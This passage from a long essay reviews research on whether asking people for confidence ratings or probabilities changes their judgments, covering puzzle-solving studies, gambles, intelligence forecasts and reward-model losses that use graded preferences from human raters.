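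But the evidence for the wording effect is weaker than that advice suggests. In the second experiment, only the "confident" group differed significantly from the controls, but it did not differ significantly from the "likely" group (p = 0.236). The estimated change in the "likely" group was more than half as large as in the "confident" group. So "likely" may produce a smaller version of the same effect, and Double and Birney doubt that it removes the effect completely.

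The effect also appeared in different groups in the two experiments. In the first, people who had predicted high scores did better when asked to rate their confidence, while those who had predicted low scores didn't change reliably. In the second, people who had predicted low scores did worse, and those who had predicted high scores didn't change reliably. One underlying pattern in noisy data could produce both results, but with p-values this close to 0.05, a larger replication is needed.

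The samples were too small to rule out an average effect either. With 34 people in each group, a simple comparison has less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Double and Birney also dropped everyone who solved two puzzles or fewer, which was 18% of the first sample and 25% of the second. If the word "confident" led some unconfident people to give up, this rule would have removed the people the word affected most.

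Neutral wording may also have a cost. Double and Birney measured how well the ratings tracked accuracy with a statistic called gamma. It takes pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with different ratings:

gamma = (pairs where the right answer has the higher rating − pairs where the wrong one does) / all such pairs

Gamma was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely", so the right answer had the higher rating in about 84% of such pairs with "confident" and 72% with "likely". A platform that replaces "confident" with "likely" to avoid disturbing its raters could therefore get ratings that are less useful for finding their mistakes.

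### A worse idea of one's own score

In *Reactivity to Confidence Ratings During Reasoning and Problem Solving*, a doctoral thesis by Double (2018), people who rated their confidence after every puzzle were worse at judging how well they had done overall. The volunteers, mostly older adults with an average age of 64, worked through a timed set of Sudoku-like puzzles and then estimated their overall score. Those who had rated their confidence were typically off by about 25 percentage points, compared with about 19 for those who had given no ratings.

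The people who gave ratings also stayed closer to the predictions they had made before they started. In their review, Double and Birney interpret this to mean that the ratings drew people's attention to what they already believed about their ability and away from how they were actually doing. The result concerns one estimate at the end of a session, so it doesn't show that the ratings of individual puzzles were poor. But it is a reason for caution about asking raters to judge their own reliability after a long shift of filling in confidence fields.

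In the same experiment, when people had to rate their confidence, those who had predicted high scores spent longer on each puzzle, while those who had predicted low scores spent less time and solved a smaller share of the puzzles they attempted. On average, the ratings changed neither the time nor the score, so the averages alone would have hidden these differences.

Double also reports that people did better on a cognitive task when they rated their confidence *before* answering. Rating forms almost never ask for confidence that early.

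### Where other studies disagree

Double and Birney's review cites a study of general knowledge questions that found no effect of confidence ratings, and a study of word-association puzzles that found little difference even when people rated their confidence several times while still working. Managers who took Raven's test did worse overall with confidence ratings than without, but better on the easy puzzles. In all three cases, the people with and without ratings took part in separate experiments, so any other difference between the experiments could have produced or hidden an effect.

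The review suggests that the findings may disagree because confidence ratings mainly affect tasks where people reason from scratch. Trying harder does little for someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia, but someone stuck on a puzzle can try another rule. Rating AI answers involves both recall and reasoning. A rater may already know that air near the horizon doesn't magnify the moon, or may have to follow a proof line by line.

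In another experiment in the review, people who gave confidence ratings did better on a reasoning test but worse on a surprise test of the rules they had been using. The rules were on the screen throughout the reasoning test, so nobody needed to memorize them. Double and Birney think the ratings made people concentrate on getting each item right at the expense of learning the material. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a one-off batch of comparisons but not for raters who are supposed to become experts.

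The other finding comes from a meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best of 94 studies in which people thought aloud while solving problems. Saying their thoughts out loud had no effect on performance, but having to explain them improved it. If a platform wants raters to think harder, this is better evidence for asking them for a reason than for asking them for a number.

### Putting a number on a gamble

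*The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality* (Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten, 1993) found that asking people to judge probabilities can bias the decisions they make afterward. Two of the three researchers explored this further in a second experiment the same year.

In the experiment reported in *The Effect of Explicit Probabilities on Decision Weights* (Erev and Wallsten, 1993), people chose among gambles that depended on events in a video game. The display gave them enough information to judge how likely each event was. One group only chose, another estimated the probabilities before choosing, and a third saw the true probabilities in place of the events.

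Both groups that had explicit probabilities paid less attention to how much money was at stake. They avoided risk more when they could win and sought it more when they could lose. Focusing on probabilities can produce both changes. Suppose one gamble offers a 20% chance of winning $20 and another offers an 80% chance of winning $4. The first is worth $4 on average and the second $3.20, but a person who thinks mainly about the probabilities takes the second, which looks cautious. If the amounts are losses, the same person prefers the 20% chance of losing $20, which looks reckless. Each choice is 80 cents worse on average than the alternative.

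Erev and Wallsten found that people who made their own estimates had lower expected profits. This is the closest thing in this literature to evidence that a number draws attention away from part of an evaluation. But the effort of producing the number can't fully explain the shift in attention, because people who were simply shown the true probabilities also became less sensitive to the amounts.

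Rottenstreich and Kivetz (2006), in *On Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment*, used the same method, but their result is harder to call harmful. They asked 396 students whether they would pay $2 to join an imaginary loyalty program at local sandwich shops. Members would earn one or two free sandwiches after buying either ten or twenty. Half of the students estimated their chance of buying enough sandwiches before deciding whether to join, and the other half estimated it afterwards.

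| Offer | Average estimated chance of earning it | Expected free sandwiches | Joined, estimate first | Joined, choice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 10, get 1 | 79% | 0.79 | 58% | 54% |
| Buy 10, get 2 | 79% | 1.58 | 79% | 57% |
| Buy 20, get 1 | 44% | 0.44 | 42% | 34% |
| Buy 20, get 2 | 44% | 0.88 | 46% | 60% |

The third column multiplies the average estimate by the reward. The most valuable offer, two sandwiches for ten purchases, attracted far more of the students who estimated first than of those who chose first. Students who chose first seem to have followed a fairness rule that a lot of buying deserves a big reward. They cared about the size of the reward when they had to buy twenty sandwiches, but hardly at all when they had to buy ten.

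In this case, estimating first did lead students to set aside a consideration, but it was a poor guide to the value of the offer, and their choices improved, though not completely. With twenty purchases, doubling the reward raised the share who joined by only four percentage points among students who estimated first, as if a low chance of winning made the prize irrelevant. Students who chose first gave much the same estimates afterwards, so they could judge their chances but apparently hadn't used that judgment when they chose.

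### Guessing an opponent's move

Economists often ask players in an experimental game what they expect their opponents to do. To find out whether the question changes how people play, Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, used a game with very lopsided payoffs. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
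| **Row plays up** | Row gets $3.80, Column gets $0 | Row gets $0, Column gets $0.20 |
| **Row plays down** | Row gets $0, Column gets $0.20 | Row gets $0.20, Column gets $0 |

Each pair played 36 rounds. Players in one group weren't asked for predictions. Those in a second group guessed their opponent's next move before each round and earned nothing for being right. Those in the third stated the probability of each move in steps of 10% and earned up to 10 cents per round for accuracy. The reward was 10 cents × (1 − the Brier score), so a player who said 70% earned 9.1 cents if the move happened and 5.1 cents if it didn't.

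Stating probabilities for a reward changed how Row players behaved in the early rounds. The simple guess had no clear effect, and Column players' behavior didn't change in either group. By the last twelve rounds, the differences between the groups of Row players had disappeared. In a longer working-paper version, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) also estimated the beliefs implied by Row players' choices. Without a belief question, Row players started out as if there were an 89% chance that Column would play left, but 40% of their opponents did so in the first round. With the rewarded question, the implied belief was 45% and the actual share was 35%.

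So the question seems to have made people think more realistically about their opponents, and Rutström and Wilcox estimate that players who weren't asked needed perhaps twenty rounds to catch up. Row players' choices also followed the expected payoffs more closely. This is nearly the reverse of crowding out, but it doesn't prove that the players made better decisions. In a single round, up pays more than down on average whenever the chance of left is above 5%, and both 89% and 45% are far above that. Rutström and Wilcox compare choices and beliefs but don't report whether the players who stated probabilities earned more.

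The experiment also doesn't show which part of the rewarded question mattered. Unlike the simple guess, the rewarded question used probabilities, paid for accuracy, and needed a payoff table and extra practice. A typical confidence field uses numbers but doesn't reward accuracy, so it falls somewhere between the two versions.

The stated probabilities were a fairly poor guide to what people did. An estimate based on the opponent's past moves predicted Row players' choices better than their own stated beliefs did. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008) found a similar gap across 14 games. On average, players failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to think harder about their opponent's incentives when stating a belief than when choosing a move.

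### Games in which asking made no difference

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker are also among the researchers who found no significant effect of the belief question on play. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Rachel Croson reported in 2000 that people contributed less if they first had to say what they expected others to give. Wilcox and Feltovich (2000), in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, ran a similar experiment and didn't see this drop. They considered several small differences between the two experiments but found none of them a fully satisfying explanation. They add that it may be hard to predict when such questions will have an unwanted effect.

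Even where Croson's effect occurs, whether it counts as harm depends on the standard, because contributing less is usually better for the individual player and worse for the group.

Rutström and Wilcox suggest two reasons for the mixed record. One is that many games were unlikely to reveal an effect. They simulated two groups of players who learned in very different ways and checked how often a standard test detected the difference in Row's early choices. With the payoffs Rutström and Wilcox had used, the test detected it 84% of the time. The rate fell to 26% when Row's larger payoff was only twice the smaller one, and with equal payoffs the test was useless.

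Rutström and Wilcox also suggest that a belief question matters when a gut reaction conflicts with careful thought. The $3.80 attracts Row to "up" before Row has considered what Column wants. Column has no such temptation and showed no effect. Rutström and Wilcox formed this idea after seeing their results, and it rests on only a few games. If they are right, a question would have the most room to change raters' verdicts on long, well-written answers that get the science wrong, because those answers also attract people before they have thought about them.

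### How much of this is crowding out?

The puzzle experiments don't support the idea that a confidence field replaces evaluation, leading raters to examine less of each answer or give less weight to what they find. A rating about colored squares can't substitute for examining a puzzle, yet it produced the same pattern as a rating of the answer itself. People's belief in themselves, and the willingness to keep trying that comes with it, explains those results better. People who doubt themselves may still evaluate less, but not because the rating takes the place of evaluation.

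The gambling experiments come closer, since people who had probabilities in front of them gave less weight to the money. The sandwich and game experiments suggest, more generally, that people who state a number before they choose give more weight to whatever the number describes. This hurts them when it leads them to neglect something important, such as the size of a prize, but helps when they would otherwise have ignored what they had to estimate, such as their chance of earning a reward or an opponent's reasons for playing right.

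Applying these results to rating forms is risky for two reasons. In the gambles, the sandwich offers and the games, people gave a number before they chose, whereas most forms ask for confidence after the verdict. The numbers also described something outside the person's own judgment, such as an event or another player's move. A rater who estimates the chance that an answer contains a false claim is doing something similar and may well read more carefully, but one who states how sure they are of their own verdict has to think about themselves, as the puzzle solvers did.

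None of these experiments recorded what people looked at, so none observed crowding out directly. The gambling result suggests a way to sharpen the test with planted errors. The seriousness of a mistake corresponds to the size of a prize, so the planted error could be either harmless, such as a misspelled drug name, or dangerous, such as a tenfold overdose. Half of the raters could state a probability before giving a verdict. If their verdicts depended less on how dangerous the error was than the other raters' verdicts did, stating a probability would have crowded out a consideration that matters.

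## Intelligence forecasts in numbers and in words

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military advisers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves, they put the chance of success at about 30%, and their written report called it "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to ask whether analysts should express their uncertainty in numbers.

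An analyst's "likely" expresses both a verdict and the confidence in it, as did the probabilities that novices gave for blood cells. Research on intelligence forecasts mostly compares confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed in numbers. It can show whether the format changes people's judgments, which is a narrower version of the first question, and whether the numbers contain extra information, which is the second. It can't show what happens when nobody asks for confidence, because everyone in these studies had to express it in some form.

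### Why agencies write "likely"

Official guidance for US intelligence analysts divides the range from impossible to certain into seven steps, each with its own terms, such as "unlikely" or "very likely". NATO uses five steps, and its "likely" covers 60% to 90%. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages to express likelihood.

One reason for this preference is that words are easier to produce and make it plain that a judgment is rough. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a survey of 442 students in which 65% preferred to give their own opinions about uncertain events in words, but 70% preferred to get other people's opinions in numbers. Words also protect analysts from being proved wrong, because a phrase like "a fair chance" can be reinterpreted to fit the outcome in a way that "30%" can't.

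When a forecast uses words, readers have to guess which probability is meant. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities. An official list of terms helps less than one might expect, because people can still interpret the same term differently in different contexts. American weather forecasters are allowed to use "chance" only for a 30% to 50% probability of rain, but when researchers asked forecasters about medicine, they interpreted a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained as 39% and a "chance" of a severe reaction to a flu shot as 18%.

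Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed about 1,200 people the NATO scale and then a forecast about the survival of displaced civilians. People who read "60% – 90%" came closer to the official meaning than people who read "likely", and giving both was no better than giving the numbers alone. The numbers helped partly because they were still on the screen when people answered, while people who read only the word had to remember the scale, as readers of real reports do.

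People who prefer forecasts in words have two main objections to numbers. The first is that numbers make forecasts look more rigorous than they are. According to a 2007 intelligence estimate, numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal asks in a leading textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance when both come from gut feeling. On this view, a president who reads "70%" will trust it too much.

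The other objection is that people find it more natural to express uncertainty in words than in numbers. The psychologist Alf Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people talked about uncertainty long before the mathematics of probability emerged in the seventeenth century. Translating a hunch into a percentage should therefore take extra effort and leave more room for bias.

### People who read the numbers

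*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested six preregistered predictions based on these objections with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online workers. The professionals were students at the National War College (208) and Air University (199). Most were US officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel.

In the experiment on reading, people considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. On seven-point scales, they rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information. Some people, chosen at random, read the probabilities in words, and the rest read them as percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, for example, it was "likely" or 65% that the hostages were in the suspected building, and "very likely" or 80% that soldiers could get them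 out alive if they were there.

People were less willing to act when forecasts used numbers, although an illusion of rigor should have made them more willing. Among online workers, support was 0.45 points lower with numbers. At Air University, it was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words. At the War College, the overall difference was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49), but support for the middle version of the hostage rescue was 0.92 points lower with numbers. That version also produced the largest drop among the online workers, and it was the only one the Air University students saw. The evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious therefore depends heavily on that one scenario.

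A second possible explanation, that numbers amplify whatever the analysts say and so make bad plans look worse and good plans look better, doesn't fit the results. Each story had a pessimistic, a middle and an optimistic version. Numbers reduced online workers' support by 0.39 points in the pessimistic version, 0.75 in the middle one and 0.16 in the optimistic one. Amplification would have reduced support most in the pessimistic version and raised it in the optimistic one.

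The last prediction about readers was that numbers would make them less interested in gathering more information. Again the opposite happened. At Air University, support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words.

Some of this caution may come from how the researchers matched words to numbers. They split the probability scale into seven equal parts, one for each term, and gave each term the midpoint of its part, rounded to the nearest 5%, so "unlikely" became 35%. But an earlier review of how people normally use these terms, which the researchers rely on elsewhere in the paper, puts "unlikely" at 16%, "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%. In the hostage story, people who read numbers saw a 35% chance of harming civilians, whereas people who read "unlikely" may have imagined a much smaller one. The chance of getting the hostages back was 0.65 × 0.80 = 52% in numbers, but 0.69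 × 0.85 = 59% if readers took the words in their usual sense. A diagram of the seven terms below the story may have reduced this difference, but people who read numbers may still have been more cautious because the plan they read about was riskier. If so, the experiment could have missed a modest illusion of rigor.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of acting on numbers. The caution doesn't seem to have come from confusion, since people who read numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

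### People who write the numbers

In the other experiment, the War College students and about half of the online workers made the estimates themselves. They answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Thirty questions were factual and five were forecasts. Each person answered either in percentages or with one of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain". Together they gave 61,901 estimates.

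To compare the two groups, the researchers had to turn words into numbers. For each question, they averaged the percentages that fell within each word's seventh of the scale. Suppose that on the Russian question, the percentages in the "very likely" range, from 72% to 85%, averaged 79%. The researchers then scored everyone who chose "very likely" on that question, and everyone who wrote a number in that range, such as 75% or 82%, as if they had answered 79%. Otherwise, the two groups' answers would have differed in how finely they divided the scale. This makes the comparison fair but removes any advantage that numbers gain from being more exact. It therefore measures only how answering in numbers affects people's rough position on the scale.

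People who answered in numbers were less accurate, as the second-language objection predicts. Their Brier scores were 14% worse among the professionals and 11% worse among the online workers. The size of the gap depends on how one scores the words:

| How the researchers scored the answers | Professionals | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage for each word and question | 14% worse in numbers | 11% worse in numbers |
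| The same, with a logarithmic score | 17% | 15% |
| Middle of each word's seventh of the scale | 11% | 10% |
| Official US ranges, with narrower extreme steps | 8% | 5% |
| Usual meaning of each word in earlier research | 6% | 4% |

The gap is smallest when the scoring follows the way people normally use the words. A person who thinks an event has a 10% chance should choose "remote" on the seven-step scale, because that step runs from 0% to 14%. But many people save "remote" for something rarer and choose "very unlikely", which counts as 15% to 28%, so their answers look less confident than they intended. Since people tend to be overconfident, this improves their scores. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser acknowledge the possibility, but some gap remained under every method they tried.

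The researchers had also made two opposite predictions about how numbers might distort estimates. Analysts who fear blame might hedge when they have to give a number that someone can check. Or their answers might become more extreme, because a person with a little doubt starts at 100% and comes down only to 90% or 95%, but in words might say "very likely", which officially reaches down to 80%. The second prediction was right. The professionals' answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50% in numbers and 19 in words, and the online workers' were 29 and 22. This extra certainty accounted for the loss of accuracy. When the researchers allowed extreme answers to reduce accuracy more in numbers than in words, the rest of the gap disappeared.

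Mathematical ability made no clear difference to the gap, which counts against the second-language explanation. If translating into numbers were the problem, the gap should have been largest among people who are bad with numbers.

The harm from answering in numbers seemed to be concentrated among the least accurate people. Without the least accurate quarter, the gap between those who used numbers and those who used words fell from 14% to 5% among the professionals and from 11% to 3% among the online workers. The more accurate half showed no reliable gap. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suggest that the least accurate people were making little effort and that training could help them. But dropping these people would shrink the gap even if numbers hurt everyone equally, because more of those dropped would have answered in numbers. Comparing the worst quarter of those who used numbers with the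 worst quarter of those who used words would avoid this problem.

Reading a number and writing one are different tasks, so the two experiments shouldn't be combined into a single claim that numbers are good or bad. Someone who reads "65%" learns something about another person's doubt, but whoever wrote it first had to decide how much doubt to express. A rater with a confidence field is like the analyst, and the developers who decide which verdicts to recheck are like the official. That people who read numbers were more cautious is therefore not evidence that a confidence field makes raters more careful. If a platform knew what each rater meant by each word, it could give both sides what they prefer by collecting words from raters and passing numbers to developers.

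### Words that people choose themselves

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) had already run a similar experiment. Participants judged how likely it was that statements about geography, population and history were true. Half of the statements were true, and each true statement had a false counterpart. Participants answered in numbers in one session and in words in another, choosing their own words rather than using an official list.

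Afterwards, each person showed what their words meant by rating how well each phrase fitted different probabilities, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Researchers call the result a membership function. Wallsten and Budescu describe several ways to reduce it to a single number, including a weighted average:

value of a phrase = sum of (probability × fit) / sum of fits

Suppose one person rates how well "a good chance" fits different probabilities, giving 0.4 to 60%, 1 to 70%, 0.6 to 80% and 0 to all others. The average probability, weighted by the ratings, is (0.24 + 0.70 + 0.48) / 2 = 71%. For another person, the same phrase might average 60%.

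With words scaled in this way, accuracy and the separate components of the accuracy score were virtually the same in both formats under all three payment schemes tested. The only differences were that people chose the middle of the scale more often when they answered in numbers and were more overconfident when they answered in words. The overconfidence result is the reverse of what Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found.

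The two differences may have the same cause. Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people with only a vague opinion write "50%" because nobody can prove it wrong, while words let them express a vague leaning. The comparison of overconfidence left out answers in the middle category. If many people with shaky opinions wrote "50%", leaving out their answers would have made the numeric forecasts look less overconfident than they were.

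Differences between the vocabularies could explain why the later experiment found that using numbers did harm. Wallsten and colleagues let people choose their own words and measured what each person meant by them. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave everyone the same seven terms and assumed that everyone used them the same way, which probably made the answers in words look more modest. The earlier study also paid people in ways meant to encourage careful answers, and Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser suspect that low motivation is part of the problem. These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them by giving some people a fixed list and letting others use their own words in the same experiment.

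The older study is a strong reason to doubt that numbers damage judgment in general, though it doesn't show that they improve it. Working out what number each rater means by each probability word would also be a lot of work for a rating platform, and the results would be no more accurate than asking for a number.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

We can learn little from either experiment about whether small differences between numbers mean anything. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. In their data, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts, all as percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

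The researchers then made these forecasts vaguer and checked how much accuracy they lost. They divided the probability scale into equal steps and replaced each forecast with the middle of its step. Seven steps represent a scale of words like the one above, and three represent "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. Two steps represent phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that the analyst thinks something is more likely than not, and are equivalent to a verdict given without a confidence rating.

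Suppose a forecaster says 97% about each of 100 events and 97 of them happen. Without rounding, the Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291. Rounding to a three-step scale changes 97% to 83.3%. As with a misreported belief, this adds the squared gap to the score, (0.833 − 0.97)², or about 0.0187.

| Format | 97% becomes | Brier score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 97% | 0.029 | |
| Seven steps | 92.9% | 0.031 | 6% |
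| Three steps | 83.3% | 0.048 | 64% |
| Two steps | 75% | 0.078 | 166% |

If a forecaster says 70% and is right 70% of the time, rounding to two steps worsens their score by only about 1%, because 70% becomes 75%. Rounding does the most harm when a forecaster has good reason to be nearly certain.

Rounding can also improve forecasts. In an overlapping set of forecasts from the same tournament, events that forecasters called 100% certain happened only 84% of the time. If these are yes-or-no forecasts, their Brier score is 0.16, and rounding them to 92.9% lowers it to 0.142, an improvement of 11%. So vaguer forecasts could plausibly have turned out to be more accurate, as some defenders of verbal forecasts had argued.

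On average they were less accurate, as the increases in Brier score show:

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Official US terms | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

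Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of forecasters each year. Their percentage losses are very large partly because their scores were close to zero to begin with, as in the example of the 97% forecaster. Their median loss was still far larger than anyone else's, at 10.2% with seven equal steps and 141.7% with two.

Untrained people, who are the most like ordinary raters, lost 15% of their accuracy when the researchers reduced their percentages to a bare verdict, but just 0.5% when the researchers rounded them to seven steps. A short scale would therefore keep most of what their numbers added to the verdict, provided that readers know exactly what each step means. Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that readers often don't when the steps are words, so replacing numbers with words probably loses more accuracy than the 0.5% from rounding.

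When forecasters outside the top group gave a probability below 14% or above 86%, rounding it to seven steps made accuracy worse on average but slightly better at the median. Rounding these forecasts improved their logarithmic scores.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues also estimated how many steps each person could use before finer distinctions stopped measurably improving accuracy. Superforecasters could use 11.3 on average. Among the rest, people who had received training, worked in teams or answered more questions could use more steps. The effect of answering more questions may be partly statistical, because small losses are easier to detect in a longer record. Education, mathematical ability and scores on a version of Raven's puzzles made no clear difference after controlling for accuracy, so there is little reason to think that people must be good at mathematics to give useful numeric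 forecasts.

Given these results, the answer to the second question is clearly yes, since the percentages contained information that a bare verdict lacks. But the results don't show that giving percentages helped anyone think, because every forecaster gave them and the researchers compared each forecast only with a vaguer version of the same forecast.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that no forecasters were assigned to use words instead of numbers. They don't think this matters much, because an analyst who picks a word from an official scale must already have a rough number in mind. But Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that people who answered in official words gave less extreme answers than people who answered in percentages, which counts against this assumption.

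Together, the two papers suggest that, for untrained people, choosing among seven words might be at least as good as giving a percentage. Untrained forecasters in the tournament gained about 0.5% from the finer scale, while online workers did 4% to 15% worse when they answered in numbers. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but the gain is so small that even a slight distortion would cancel it. The best forecasters gained far more from exact numbers, and the more accurate half of participants in the earlier experiment showed no measurable harm from using them.

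### What the forecasters had that raters lack

Tournament forecasters' confidence matched their accuracy unusually closely. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. The gap was about two points, compared with nine in an earlier review of research on overconfidence. It was this small even though the sponsor had left out questions that looked too easy, and people are usually more overconfident on hard ones.

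Part of this success came from an hour of online training. It taught people to check how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to watch for overconfidence. They also took a test in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the training or not, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained people working alone by 2.0. In teams, the figures were 2.8 without training and 0.7 with it. Training worked mainly by lowering people's confidence, while teamwork mainly made them right more often. The benefit of training lasted for the whole forecasting year.

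Even the untrained people who worked alone had advantages that few raters have. They knew that the researchers would calculate a Brier score for every forecast once the outcome was known. After the first ten questions closed, they saw their average score and a leaderboard, both updated each time another question closed. The form required a probability for every possible outcome, which tends to reduce inflated estimates. They could revise a forecast whenever they learned something new, and they could skip questions. Most spent several hours a week on research, and they were paid $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy. Almost two-thirds had a master's degree or a doctorate.

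A rater who compares two explanations of the moon illusion usually never learns whether their verdict was right, and often no later outcome will show it. A platform could mix in comparisons with known answers and score raters on those, but it would have to create these comparisons, which may not be possible for matters of taste.

It isn't clear which of these advantages matters most. Everyone in the tournament received scores and feedback, so Moore and colleagues had no comparison group without them. They believe feedback was important, but forecasters were well calibrated from the start and didn't improve with years of experience. If learning from feedback were the main cause of their good calibration, it should have improved over time. Knowing from the first day that someone would check their numbers may have mattered more.

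The forecasters also rated themselves on a five-point scale for each question. They rated their expertise in the first two years and their confidence in the forecast, from "not at all" to "extremely", in the third. Neither rating was strongly related to accuracy, even though the same people's percentages closely matched the outcomes. Perhaps people took the confidence question to be about how much they knew. Intelligence agencies use "confidence" in a similar sense, to mean how solid the basis of an estimate is. In that sense, anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A rater who sees "Confidence: Low, Medium, High" under a verdict could misunderstand it in the same way, and choose "High" after reading both answers thoroughly and finding almost no difference in quality.

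## Reward models trained on graded preferences

A rater who chooses "much better" over "slightly better" tells the developer something that a plain choice leaves out. The developer can ignore the grade, use it to decide which comparisons to keep, or build it into the formula that trains the reward model. Developers have tried all of these, which provides direct evidence on the third question, whether using the extra answer improves the result. Some of the same work bears on the second question, whether the grade carries information. None of it can answer the first question, because all raters for a given dataset used the same graded form. Most of these grades also express strength of preference rather than confidence.

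### Llama 2 adds a margin and Llama 3 drops it

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of chat models, describes about 1.4 million comparisons by human raters. Raters marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The last option covers both a tiny difference and a rater who can't tell which response is better.

On new comparisons about helpfulness, the reward model agreed with the rater 80.7% of the time when the grade was "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the bottom grade, which is barely above chance. Raters also agreed with one another more often about the clearer pairs. Verdicts with higher grades were therefore easier to predict, but this doesn't show that they were more often correct.

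To use the grades, the developers changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and it shrinks as d grows. The developers subtracted a margin m, larger for higher grades, to get −log σ(d − m). A pair that a rater graded "significantly better" then keeps a high penalty until the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one.

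Adding margins raised average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones, and the improvement came mainly on pairs that were already easy to tell apart. Margins also split the reward model's scores into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made the split worse. The developers warned that this could affect later training, because some methods that train a chatbot on these scores are sensitive to how the scores are spread.

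A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) removed the margin because its benefit had diminished as the dataset grew. A likely reason is that a large dataset already shows indirectly how strong preferences are. If raters nearly always agree on one kind of comparison and split on another, a reward model trained without the margin learns a wide score gap for the first and a narrow one for the second. Better chatbots may be another reason. During the Llama 2 project, a growing share of comparisons received the weakest preference grade, where a margin helps least.

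Llama 3's raters still gave four grades, but the lowest was "marginally better", with no mention of being unsure. Meta trained only on pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". The summarization researchers had found that discarding low-confidence labels made their reward model worse, but Meta had far more data, and its raters were grading how much better one response was rather than their confidence. The Llama 3 report doesn't compare training with and without the filter, so it isn't clear how much the grades helped.

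Lambert writes that using the strength of raters' preferences has improved some models but has not become standard practice. Most developers still reduce graded data to which answer the rater preferred.

### Three ways to use a grade

Two other losses compete with the margin. The scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by the grade, which has the same effect as showing the model a strongly graded pair several times. The soft-label loss treats the verdict as only probably right, with probability p:

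Margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

Scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

Soft-label loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

Suppose the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the grade is m = 3, and p = 0.75. The margin loss is −log σ(−2) = 2.13. The scaled loss is 3 × 0.313 = 0.94. The soft-label loss is 0.75 × 0.313 + 0.25 × 1.313 = 0.56.

The push in the table is how quickly each loss falls as the gap widens, and it drives training. A positive push widens the gap, and a negative one narrows it.

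| Loss | Value at d = 1 | Push at d = 1 | Push at d = 3 | Push at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Soft label, p = 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

The margin and scaled losses always push the gap d wider, though more weakly as it grows. The soft-label loss has a minimum where its negative gradient, p − σ(d), is zero, which happens at d = log(p / (1 − p)). For a label of p = 0.75, this gap is log 3, or about 1.10, and the model gives the preferred answer a 75% chance of winning, matching the label. At a wider gap, the model would be more certain than the rater was, so training narrows it.

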